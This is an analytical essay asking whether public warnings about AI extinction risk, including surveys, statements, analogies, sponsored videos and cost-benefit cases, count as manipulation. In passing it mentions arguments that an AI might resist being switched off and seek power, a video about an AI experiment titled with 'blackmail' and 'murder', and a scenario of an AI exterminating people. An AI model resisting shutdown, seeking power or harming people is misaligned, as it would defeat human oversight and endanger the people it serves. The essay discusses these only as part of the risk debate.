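On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the anonymous answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

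For the main question, the 89 people estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies go on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 keeping them the same.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
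|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 60 per cent in the first row represents nine people. They chose from seven ranges, so someone who went from 59 to 61 per cent would count as having moved 20 points. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask how familiar people had been with the subject, and by then someone impressed by the talk might have decided that she had known very little beforehand.

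The audience was unusual too. Before Soares began, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* estimates that 59 per cent of American adults agree with the same sentence, and that 68 per cent worry little or not at all in their daily lives about what AI might do. People who come out on a weekday evening for a book with that title may respond to it quite differently from the rest of the country.

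Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves outnumber downward ones by the ratio they observed than if the two are equally common. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the change, but the figure doesn't show what caused it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel they ought to give a higher answer. A control group from the same sort of audience could have heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite. If that group's answers had fallen by six points, we would suspect that people follow whichever confident speaker they heard last.

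Both authors were also on the stage. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had written the book under discussion, so he was measuring the effect of his own argument. The answers were anonymous and the paper describes its methods in detail, so fabrication or gross error is unlikely. But researchers with no stake in the result might have chosen a more demanding comparison.

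Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people with little earlier familiarity. People who raised their estimate of the danger also tended to become more confident in that estimate. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. It does show that their beliefs changed, but not that they changed for good reasons.

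Suppose Soares explains to an audience why an AI might resist being switched off. One woman, who had never heard the argument, sees that it follows from things she already accepts and becomes more confident. The man beside her loses the thread, but he becomes more confident too because the speaker is calm and the hall has gone quiet. They tick the same boxes on a questionnaire. Iago's manipulation also made Othello more certain, so a rise in confidence doesn't show whether a listener was persuaded by the argument.

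The pattern across the table fits both explanations. Experts may have kept their views because they already knew the arguments, or because they were harder to sway. In a follow-up, researchers could ask people a week later to explain the argument and the best objection to it. They could also give half of a new audience a version with a serious reasoning mistake. People who followed the argument should find the faulty version less convincing.

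In his survey, Field randomly assigned people with a background in machine learning to read one of four texts. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Three of the texts were warnings: a sober one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so he could have missed any effect that wasn't fairly large.

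Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. When Field asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field doesn't say which text this person had read. So at least some specialists look for the evidence behind a dramatic story, but people who work on machine learning should find that easier than most.

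### Would a smaller chance get a smaller response?

None of these studies tests the central accusation, that enormous stakes make people ignore the odds. To test this, researchers would have to give different people the same warning with different probabilities. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment about an AI catastrophe, although it is the one most needed to assess the charge of manipulation.

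The closest evidence is *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people said the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. So people treat probability as relevant when asked directly, and their threshold for top priority is far above the 1 per cent that Nanda thought enough to justify working on the problem.

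However, people don't always follow the thresholds they state. Someone who gives a threshold of 30 per cent in a survey might still sign the campaigner's petition when the risk is one in a million. The stated threshold may also depend on how the question is worded, as estimates of extinction risk do.

Naming a cause can change how worried people say they are. In a YouGov poll, 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when the question gave no cause. Concern was higher about several specific causes, including AI. YouGov calls this an instance of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it, because extinction by AI cannot be more probable than extinction by any cause. The label fits only if people's concern is meant to reflect how likely they think extinction is, and some of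 it may be anger at the companies building AI.

A proper test could use the campaigner's speech. One group would hear that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, and other groups would hear 1 per cent, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Every group would also hear where the figure came from and how much the petition was expected to reduce it. The researchers would then count signatures and ask listeners how frightened they were and how likely they now thought extinction was. The last question would separate listeners who neglected the speaker's number from those who didn't believe it.

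People are also bad at telling small numbers apart when the subject is unemotional, so the researchers would need a second set of groups who heard about an unemotional loss with the same four probabilities. If lower probabilities barely reduced signatures in either set, the cause would be how people handle small numbers. If they reduced signatures for the unemotional loss but not for extinction, the critics would have strong evidence that the stakes were leading people to disregard the odds.

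Fewer signatures at a lower stated probability would not be enough to clear the warnings of manipulation, because the size of the drop matters. In Sunstein's arsenic experiment, a tenfold increase in risk roughly doubled what students would pay to eliminate it. If people responded to AI risk in the same way, they would take probability into account, but only weakly. Cutting the chance from 10 per cent to one in a million would make the expected loss 100,000 times smaller, but would reduce what they would pay only to about a thirtieth.

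The test would be more useful now than in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all collected their data before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation made extinction a subject for prime-time television. Axios reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm rather than as a thought experiment about probability. Advocates have also turned to online video, after a decade in which donors tried to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nobody in the three studies watched a sponsored video by a presenter they already liked and trusted, and that trust might influence viewers more than any number in the script.

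### Violence

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes a different charge, that apocalyptic language may be encouraging attacks because people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and accept more extreme measures. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to Abrams, the suspect had told a podcast's makers that AI would probably end the human race, and had written a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

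A case like the attack on Altman's home can show that a violent person gives fear of AI as one of his reasons, but not that public warnings caused the fear or that he would have lived peacefully without it. A single case also can't show how often warnings lead to violence. Measuring that would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't, and attacks are so rare that even a large study might find none in either group.

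Abrams also counts very different statements as apocalyptic, from Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist to Altman's mild remark to senators that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks and to avoid "doomerism", but that advice is hard for someone who sincerely believes there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die to follow. Such a person can state the figure plainly, explain where it comes from and condemn violence. If a listener turns violent anyway, that is terrible, but it is not evidence that the speaker manipulated him or that the warning was false.

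## Do actual AI-risk appeals meet the criteria?

Nobody outside a campaign knows what the writer of a video title was thinking, so we have to apply the accounts of manipulation to real messages about AI by looking at what speakers said, what they left out, and what they did when somebody corrected them.

### The pure wager

Under the pure wager, any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. People might understandably call this manipulative. Anyone who accepts it has to act regardless of the evidence about probability, so a speaker who relies on it never has to produce any evidence.

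On the other hand, Leben says openly that the size of the chance doesn't matter, so a listener who finds that absurd can object. He also set the argument out in numbered premises and published a reply to it, which someone trying to trick people would be unlikely to do. He mentions an old moral objection to Pascal, that people should believe something because they have good reason to think it true, not because believing it benefits them. That objection applies to a speaker who wins support with the wager, but such a speaker has at least told listeners what reason they are being given.

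Roko's Basilisk is a nastier wager that is popular with some people in the technology industry. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* describes it as a thought experiment about an all-powerful future AI that punishes everyone who foresaw it and then opposed it or refused to help. On this argument, prudent people should help build the AI. This resembles pressure because it attaches a penalty to saying no, although the speaker doesn't control the penalty. Its conclusion is also the opposite of the one drawn from the wager against AI, which is a good reason to trust neither argument.

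The pure wager is a bad argument, but someone can offer it honestly. It becomes manipulative if a speaker knows about the mirror-image argument and hides it, or appeals to infinite stakes after failing to support a figure. Such speakers are hard to find among the people who warn about AI. Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda all put the risk at around 10 per cent or more, and someone who believes that does not need the wager.

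### One sentence and its signatories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories, who included Hinton, Altman and Amodei, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and proposed no policy. The organisers wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

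Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the one-sentence statement. Within days he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

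His complaint suggests the best case against the statement. A sentence with two readings attracts signatures from people who hold either view, and reporters then count all of them as supporting the more alarming one. The signatories give no reasons, so readers can be persuaded only by who signed. If the organisers had chosen ambiguous wording to make experts seem more united than they were, that would be trickery by Noggle's definition.

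Nothing suggests that they did. "Extinction" is the fifth word of the sentence, so it was not hidden. A sentence meant for hundreds of signatories has to leave out whatever they disagree about. The wording also doesn't seem to terrify readers. Rethink Priorities estimates that most American adults agree with the sentence and that most worry little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, so a good number must do both.

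The statement doesn't look manipulative by any of the accounts, but people can misuse it. Signing it shows that a person thinks the risk deserves priority. A campaigner who cites the signatories as proof that experts expect extinction attributes to them a forecast they didn't make, and at least one signatory has publicly rejected that forecast.

### The aircraft

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. They compared this to boarding an aircraft when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone on it will die.

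The figure came from a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2022. Just over 700 researchers replied, and only some of them were asked this question, so "half of AI researchers" meant far fewer people than the audience probably imagined. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. Researchers who were asked a more general question, about AI causing such a catastrophe in any way, gave a median of 5 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. The higher median for the loss-of-control question must be partly due to the wording or to who happened to answer. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* gives medians of 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the phrasing, for the larger survey that followed.

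The word "engineers" misleads more than the number does, because it gives the surveyed researchers' guesses an authority they haven't earned. People who build an aircraft know its parts and have tested them, like the engineers who warned NASA about *Challenger*. Most of the researchers had published papers on machine learning but had not built the systems at issue, and nobody has tested a superintelligence.

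In fairness to Harris and Raskin, correcting the figures would not change a traveller's mind. If half the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 per cent and the other half put it at zero, the average would be 5 per cent, and nobody would board. People would refuse even at one in 200. The comparison also doesn't exaggerate researchers' average concern, since their mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2 per cent.

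However, a passenger who refuses to board a plane avoids all the risk of the flight and merely arrives late. Nobody can avoid the risk from AI this way. A government that tried to stop AI development would give up whatever good AI might do, and other countries might develop it anyway. By asking the audience to imagine deciding whether to board, Harris and Raskin made the baseline probability of catastrophe look like the marginal one, the amount by which a choice would reduce it.

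Later that month they repeated the comparison in a *New York Times* essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, this time mentioning disempowerment as well as extinction. That is some evidence that they cared whether people understood the survey, although readers could still think that all 700 researchers had answered the question. The comparison seems to be a loose analogy from two people who believed its conclusion. Someone who repeats it today has less excuse, because critics have been publishing objections to the figure for years.

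### The September estimates and the sponsored videos

Hubinger's post of September 2026 is easier to defend. According to Defector, he wrote "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", so readers could see that the figure was his own judgement. He also said that current models are not an extinction threat, which someone who only wanted to frighten people would have left out. The case against him is that he didn't explain how he reached 10 per cent, and millions of people saw the number.

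Coxon made a broader claim about what "the people building AI" believe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, distinguishes what Coxon can testify to from the parts of his warning that Marcus regards as speculation outside Coxon's expertise. Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, so he can report what many of his colleagues think, though presumably not all of them. "Many of the people building AI" would have been safer and less alarming wording.

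Some of the sceptics' comparisons are no better supported. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow and wiping us out. He calls it a made-up risk that people know from films. Kaplan is probably as sincere as Hubinger, but he uses the aliens to make the danger sound silly, and he doesn't show how he arrived at his low probability, just as Hubinger doesn't for his high one.

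A clearly labelled sponsored video is not covert influence, and the evidence of hidden payments is stronger against the industry's supporters than against those who warn of AI risk. The titles are harder to excuse. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" after his first version flopped. He chose the word for its effect on viewers, which is close to what Klenk means by carelessness, even if the video itself describes the experiment fairly. ControlAI's title about a 17-second trick suggests a larger effect on the risk than any single viewer is likely to have.

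A paid presenter may not share the sponsor's beliefs. Hank Green leans towards thinking extinction by AI is a silly idea, yet ControlAI sponsored an episode of his programme. By the speaker's standard, a presenter who tries to make viewers more afraid than he thinks they should be is manipulating them, even if his sponsor is sincere. But a presenter who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still honestly report what experts fear, or describe other dangers. The sponsorship alone does not show which of these Green did.

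### Sincere speakers

The critics have not shown that any of these speakers was insincere. The table assumes that they all meant what they said.

| Message | Manipulative by the speaker's standard? | By the objective standard? | By Klenk's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pure wager | No | Only if it frightens people more than the danger warrants | Yes, if the speaker uses it to avoid giving evidence |
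| The 2023 statement | No | The same | Probably not |
| The aircraft comparison | No | The same | Doubtful |
| Hubinger's estimate | No | The same | Probably not |
| The "murder" title | No | The same | Probably |

By the speaker's standard, none of the five messages is manipulative, because the only test is good faith. That makes the standard of little use in a debate where most people mean what they say. By the objective standard, the verdict depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible will probably judge all five messages manipulative, and someone who expects it will judge none of them manipulative. Only Klenk's account distinguishes between the messages using evidence an outsider can collect.

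In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related charge of carelessness, that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom". He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who believed that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with prospects so bleak, people should focus on themselves and their loved ones. *A detailed critique of one section*, which quotes the passage, replies that some writers have thought hard about these effects, and that the enormous value of a good future is a reason for hope.

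The survey doesn't show that warnings made anyone give up, since gloomy people may be more likely both to expect the worst and to keep to themselves. But a campaigner should be able to say what he would do if he learned that his warnings made people give up. If he would continue anyway because the warnings brought in donations, he is careless in Klenk's sense.

### The argument from motive

Many critics focus on who benefits from the message. Defector suggests that insiders warn of extinction for "cynical marketing reasons", or because it flatters them to think that the fate of humanity depends on their work. It parodies their argument by claiming a 2 per cent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment, so everyone had better put money into blogs. It adds that nearly all of these insiders still work at the companies they say may kill us, but grants that they may believe their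 own warnings.

Keeping the job is weak evidence of bad faith. A researcher may think that somebody will build superintelligence whatever he does, and that he can make it a little safer from the inside. This belief is convenient for someone on a large salary, but he may still hold it sincerely. Defector also says that insiders overwhelmingly want people to accept AI as inevitable, not to slow it down. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal, quoted by Noahpinion, that "we must slow the pace", though a slowdown could still benefit the leading companies.

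Some people who warn about AI risk gain nothing from an AI company's success. Hinton left Google before he began speaking freely. Noahpinion lists several others who gave public warnings when they left OpenAI or Anthropic, including Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company when he seemed likely to lose his shares for refusing, although OpenAI later let him keep them.

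People who play down the danger have financial interests too. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had backed out of giving a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC. The first $25 million doesn't make the fund's claims about regulation false.

How much a speaker's motive should count depends on whether he would have given the same warning if it were false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. She thinks an executive whose company gains from alarm would issue a warning with a probability of 90 per cent if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it weren't. His warning should multiply her odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 1.5 per cent. She also hears a warning from an employee who had to give up money to speak. She thinks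 he would do this with a probability of 20 per cent if the danger were real and 2 per cent if it weren't. Taken on its own, his warning should multiply her odds by 10, which would raise her estimate from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

If the executive would have issued the warning whether or not AI was dangerous, a listener learns nothing from it and should keep her estimate of the risk at 1 per cent. Critics are therefore mistaken when they treat a selfish warning as evidence that AI is safe.

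A real resignation deserves less weight than the one in this example. A large company employs many people, and the most frightened are the most likely to leave, so somebody would probably resign with a warning even if the fear were unfounded. Giving up money also shows only that a person is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong, as were those who sold their houses because they believed prophecies that failed.

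A speaker's motive matters much less when listeners can check the argument themselves. If Amodei says that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, his shares in Anthropic have no bearing on whether he is right. But if a speaker gives an estimate without explaining it, listeners' only reason to believe it is that the speaker does, so the speaker's motive matters more. Speakers can therefore make questions about their income less relevant by showing how they reached their estimates.

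### Alexander and Pinker

Advocates reply that critics often make accusations about motives and manipulation instead of answering the argument. In *AI #189* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says the main strategy for halting the growth of public concern is ad hominem attacks on everyone associated with AI safety. Some of the attacks on Coxon fit that description. Marcus thinks the extinction forecast is absurd, but objects to lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and to a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence.

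Contempt among people who study AI's dangers is not new. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing until he went to work on safety at OpenAI and discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

The counter-charge was central to a public quarrel between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on AI, writing that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He accused Pinker of saying, or of promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventional lives.

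Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", apologised for any inadvertent offence and denied having insulted Alexander. He still considered most of the doomers' scenarios preposterous, but said people should not confuse attacking an idea with attacking a person.

Pinker also argued that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people to clever people and finally to an all-knowing machine. Any real intelligence, he wrote, is good at some problems and not at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports his further argument that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would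 become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He thinks careful engineering with independent oversight would reduce those dangers, and that talk of doom does nothing to reduce them.

In his reply, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he had not proposed the debate to seek truth. He imagined reading Pinker's own words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. But he answered Pinker's arguments before questioning his honour. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if progress continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He said Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve further, and had been wrong each time. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about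 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

Alexander also recalled a 2017 spoof that argued machines can't be larger than humans. It claimed that size has no single meaning, since a snake is long but not tall, and that nothing can therefore be larger than a human, even though a cruise ship is.

The cruise ship example is a good answer to the claim that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare. It does not show that a cleverer machine would want to harm us, or would be able to. A reader who raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 20 per cent because of this example alone would have raised it much too much.

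The exchange supports the counter-charge only in part. Pinker's letter answered the doomers with reasons, but some of his earlier remarks were less scrupulous. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements. The habit was building long arguments out of dubious assumptions. Readers can test that criticism against any particular argument, but the remark about membership only singles out people to distrust. Alexander combined a detailed answer with a threat of public humiliation, which would be pressure if he had meant it seriously.

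Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He opened with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI exterminates almost everyone with biological weapons. He then gave Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three. He acknowledged that Alexander had named no date, but added that *AI 2027* had treated 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely year. A hasty reader could conclude that Alexander expected everyone to die in 2027, although the passage puts the killing in mid-2030. Pinker hid nothing, but he too framed the matter in a way that made his opponent look worse.

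In Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker dismisses Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". The complaint about false precision is fair, but it doesn't give a government any other odds to use. Robbins's imaginary Rand also observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned, so they are closer than their letters suggest.

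A critic who calls a warning manipulative and also answers its argument is not evading that argument. The counter-charge of evasion is fair against someone who makes only the accusation. But advocates are themselves being evasive when they make that charge against critics like Marcus, who defended Coxon's character and then disputed his forecast.

### Promises of vast benefits

People who promote AI also combine enormous stakes with probabilities that nobody has measured. Leben lists an end to poverty, disease, boredom and warfare among the possible gains, and uses these gains to settle the question after his two infinite losses cancel out. He doesn't estimate how likely AI is to produce any of them.

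About 60 million people die each year. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will prevent nearly all deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to up to 600,000 more deaths in expectation, and a speaker could use that number to shame anyone who wants to wait. But if the same delay lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, it would save an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. The decision depends on two made-up probabilities, and a speaker who mentions only one leaves out half of what the listener needs to weigh.

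The accounts of manipulation apply to appeals to hope as well as appeals to fear. An executive who promises investors that AI will end disease, but privately expects only a better office assistant, is manipulating them by the speaker's standard. If he believes the promise and it is false, he may be manipulating them by the objective standard. If he picks whichever promise raises the most money, without caring whether investors learn how uncertain it is, he is careless in Klenk's sense. The clearest cases of covert influence in this debate are also on the optimists' side. Influencers published praise for American AI without making clear who had paid for it.

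The argument from motive is stronger against promises than against warnings. A company that promises cures obviously gains by attracting customers and investors. Explaining how it gains by telling people that its product might kill them requires a theory of how fear works as advertising.

Leben's rival catastrophe, in which humanity dies out for want of a superintelligence, implies a promise as extreme as the wager against AI. He illustrates it with Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), in which a civilisation spread across the universe depends on AI and wants to know whether it can escape the eventual death of the stars. Leben puts the catastrophe well above his threshold for plausibility, but calls this "only a personal credence". Like Hubinger, who writes "personally", he is candid that the judgement is his own but doesn't explain how he reached it.

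Leben compares the idea to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons have kept the peace between large states since 1945. He calls Waltz's claim extremely contentious and does not defend it. He uses it to argue that opponents of a dangerous technology have to consider what might happen without it. That is reasonable, but the technology's promoters should then estimate the chance of rescue too. If they say that any plausible chance is enough, they are making Pascal's wager.

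Promises have one advantage over extinction warnings because people can check some promises along the way. Trials show whether a drug works, and a company that promises cures for ten years without producing any will lose its credibility. Delay also harms individual patients and humanity differently. A patient who dies while governments hesitate will never benefit from a later cure, so her loss is as permanent as extinction would be. Humanity could still have the cure, which is why people who fear extinction would rather err by waiting too long.

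## How have advocates changed their case, and does that answer the charge?

Many people who warn about AI no longer argue from a tiny chance of losing trillions of future lives. Some count only people alive today. Others argue that catastrophe is likely, or talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

### Leaving out the far future

In the early 2020s effective altruists often introduced newcomers to AI risk through longtermism, the view that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. Nanda thought this was a needless obstacle. He gives distant generations much less weight than people alive today and doesn't really think of himself as a longtermist, but he works on AI safety. Each extra premise gives listeners another chance to disagree, so he kept only his 1 per cent claim about AI and a second claim, that biological threats such as engineered pandemics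 have at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction in his lifetime.

Nanda's case for the 1 per cent starts with the human brain, which evolved under severe constraints, including the width of the birth canal, so engineers may well be able to do better. Gorillas survive mainly because people want them to, and humanity might come to depend on cleverer machines in the same way. An AI that outdid people at important tasks, made plans and understood how power works might also have reason to seek power for itself. Nanda says the argument is by no means obviously right, but is plausible enough to justify 1 per cent. A sceptic can dispute any step without first settling how much unborn people matter.

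Two months later, Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, made a similar proposal more bluntly. He told readers under about 50 that AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and admitted that he meant the phrasing to be inflammatory. He relied on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He argued on practical grounds that the shorter pitch leads listeners to raise the right objection. They ask whether there is really a high chance that they will die soon, instead of whether anyone can foresee the effects of their actions on the year 30,000.

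Counting only the living also limits what an advocate can justify. Alexander calculated that a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which effective charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that anyone was asking for $30 million to reduce the risk by so little, partly because nobody can reliably calculate numbers that low. An advocate who accepts his calculation has to show that $30 million would reduce the risk by more than one in a million.

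William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied in a comment on Alexander's post that he gets nervous when people promote anything other than what they fundamentally believe. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will give up beef and eat more chicken. Likewise, someone who hears only that AI might kill him may decide that its benefits to him, possibly including a vastly longer life, are worth the risk.

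MacAskill was worried about the campaign's results, but his point is also relevant to candour. A speaker who cares mainly about the far future but mentions only the danger to the listener's family is leaving out his main reason. That isn't trickery if he believes the danger is real, because it gives the listener a good reason whatever the speaker's own motive. Nanda doesn't have this problem, because the short case is the one that persuades him.

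### What should a government pay?

Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed version of the present-generation case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think longtermist arguments justify too much sacrifice to guide a democracy. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would throw it out. Shulman and Thornley therefore apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

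In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as possible causes. From Ord's estimates they derive a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. This gives the average American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research.

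| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $400 billion |
| Reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) |
| Chance that a given American dies if one happens | 5 in 9 |
| American population | 330 million |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value of saving one life | $7 million |
| Value of those lives if saved at once | $1.27 trillion |
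| Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost by $246 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. Their value of a life, $7 million, is the lowest that the Department of Transportation uses, and their discount rate, 7 per cent, is the highest that the government's regulatory office recommends. They also count only Americans. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive now, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if nobody else were counted.

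This calculation uses no astronomical number. The value of the lives at stake is fixed before anyone states a probability, so a speaker can't raise it to persuade a doubtful listener. Evidence could change the conclusion, and by that test this is ordinary expected-value reasoning.

The result now depends on the assumption that the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by 0.05 points instead, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the cost, and the government should turn the programme down. The break-even point on these inputs is about 0.062 points, or 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

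To defend the lower figure, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever we are unsure about. They say it "seems plausible to us" that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The 1.85 per cent figure isn't evidence for it either, because it is a baseline probability, and Thornley himself later warned against confusing that with the marginal one.

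AI is also a small part of the programme. An itemised budget of about $320 billion allots nearly $300 billion to preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion to research on AI safety and governance. The pandemic spending would be worthwhile even if no pandemic larger than COVID-19 ever came. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

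Nobody can make a similar argument for AI from past cases. With the same cautious inputs, $10 billion of AI research would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to be worth its cost. That seems a small reduction, and people who take the danger seriously will probably think research can achieve it, but a sceptic can reasonably ask how they know. The present-generation case therefore answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging, but not the complaint that advocates offer numbers in place of evidence.

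To keep the accounting honest, Shulman and Thornley add that people should not count future lives in a project's cost per life saved and then tell a government that the project costs less per life than the government usually pays. They argue that if a government funded everything that passed such a test, most of its citizens would reject the cost.

### Saying that catastrophe is likely

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares abandon small-probability reasoning, so the charge of Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to their case. Critics instead say that the two men are far more certain than their evidence allows.

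Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim supported by "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Clara Collier, a more sympathetic reader, thinks in *More Was Possible* that some of the book's examples don't quite make sense and that it doesn't fully explain its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's title leads readers to expect it to be full of evidence, and that it isn't. They have a stake in this, since they report that their critics say their work will destroy the world, but readers can check the complaint against the book.

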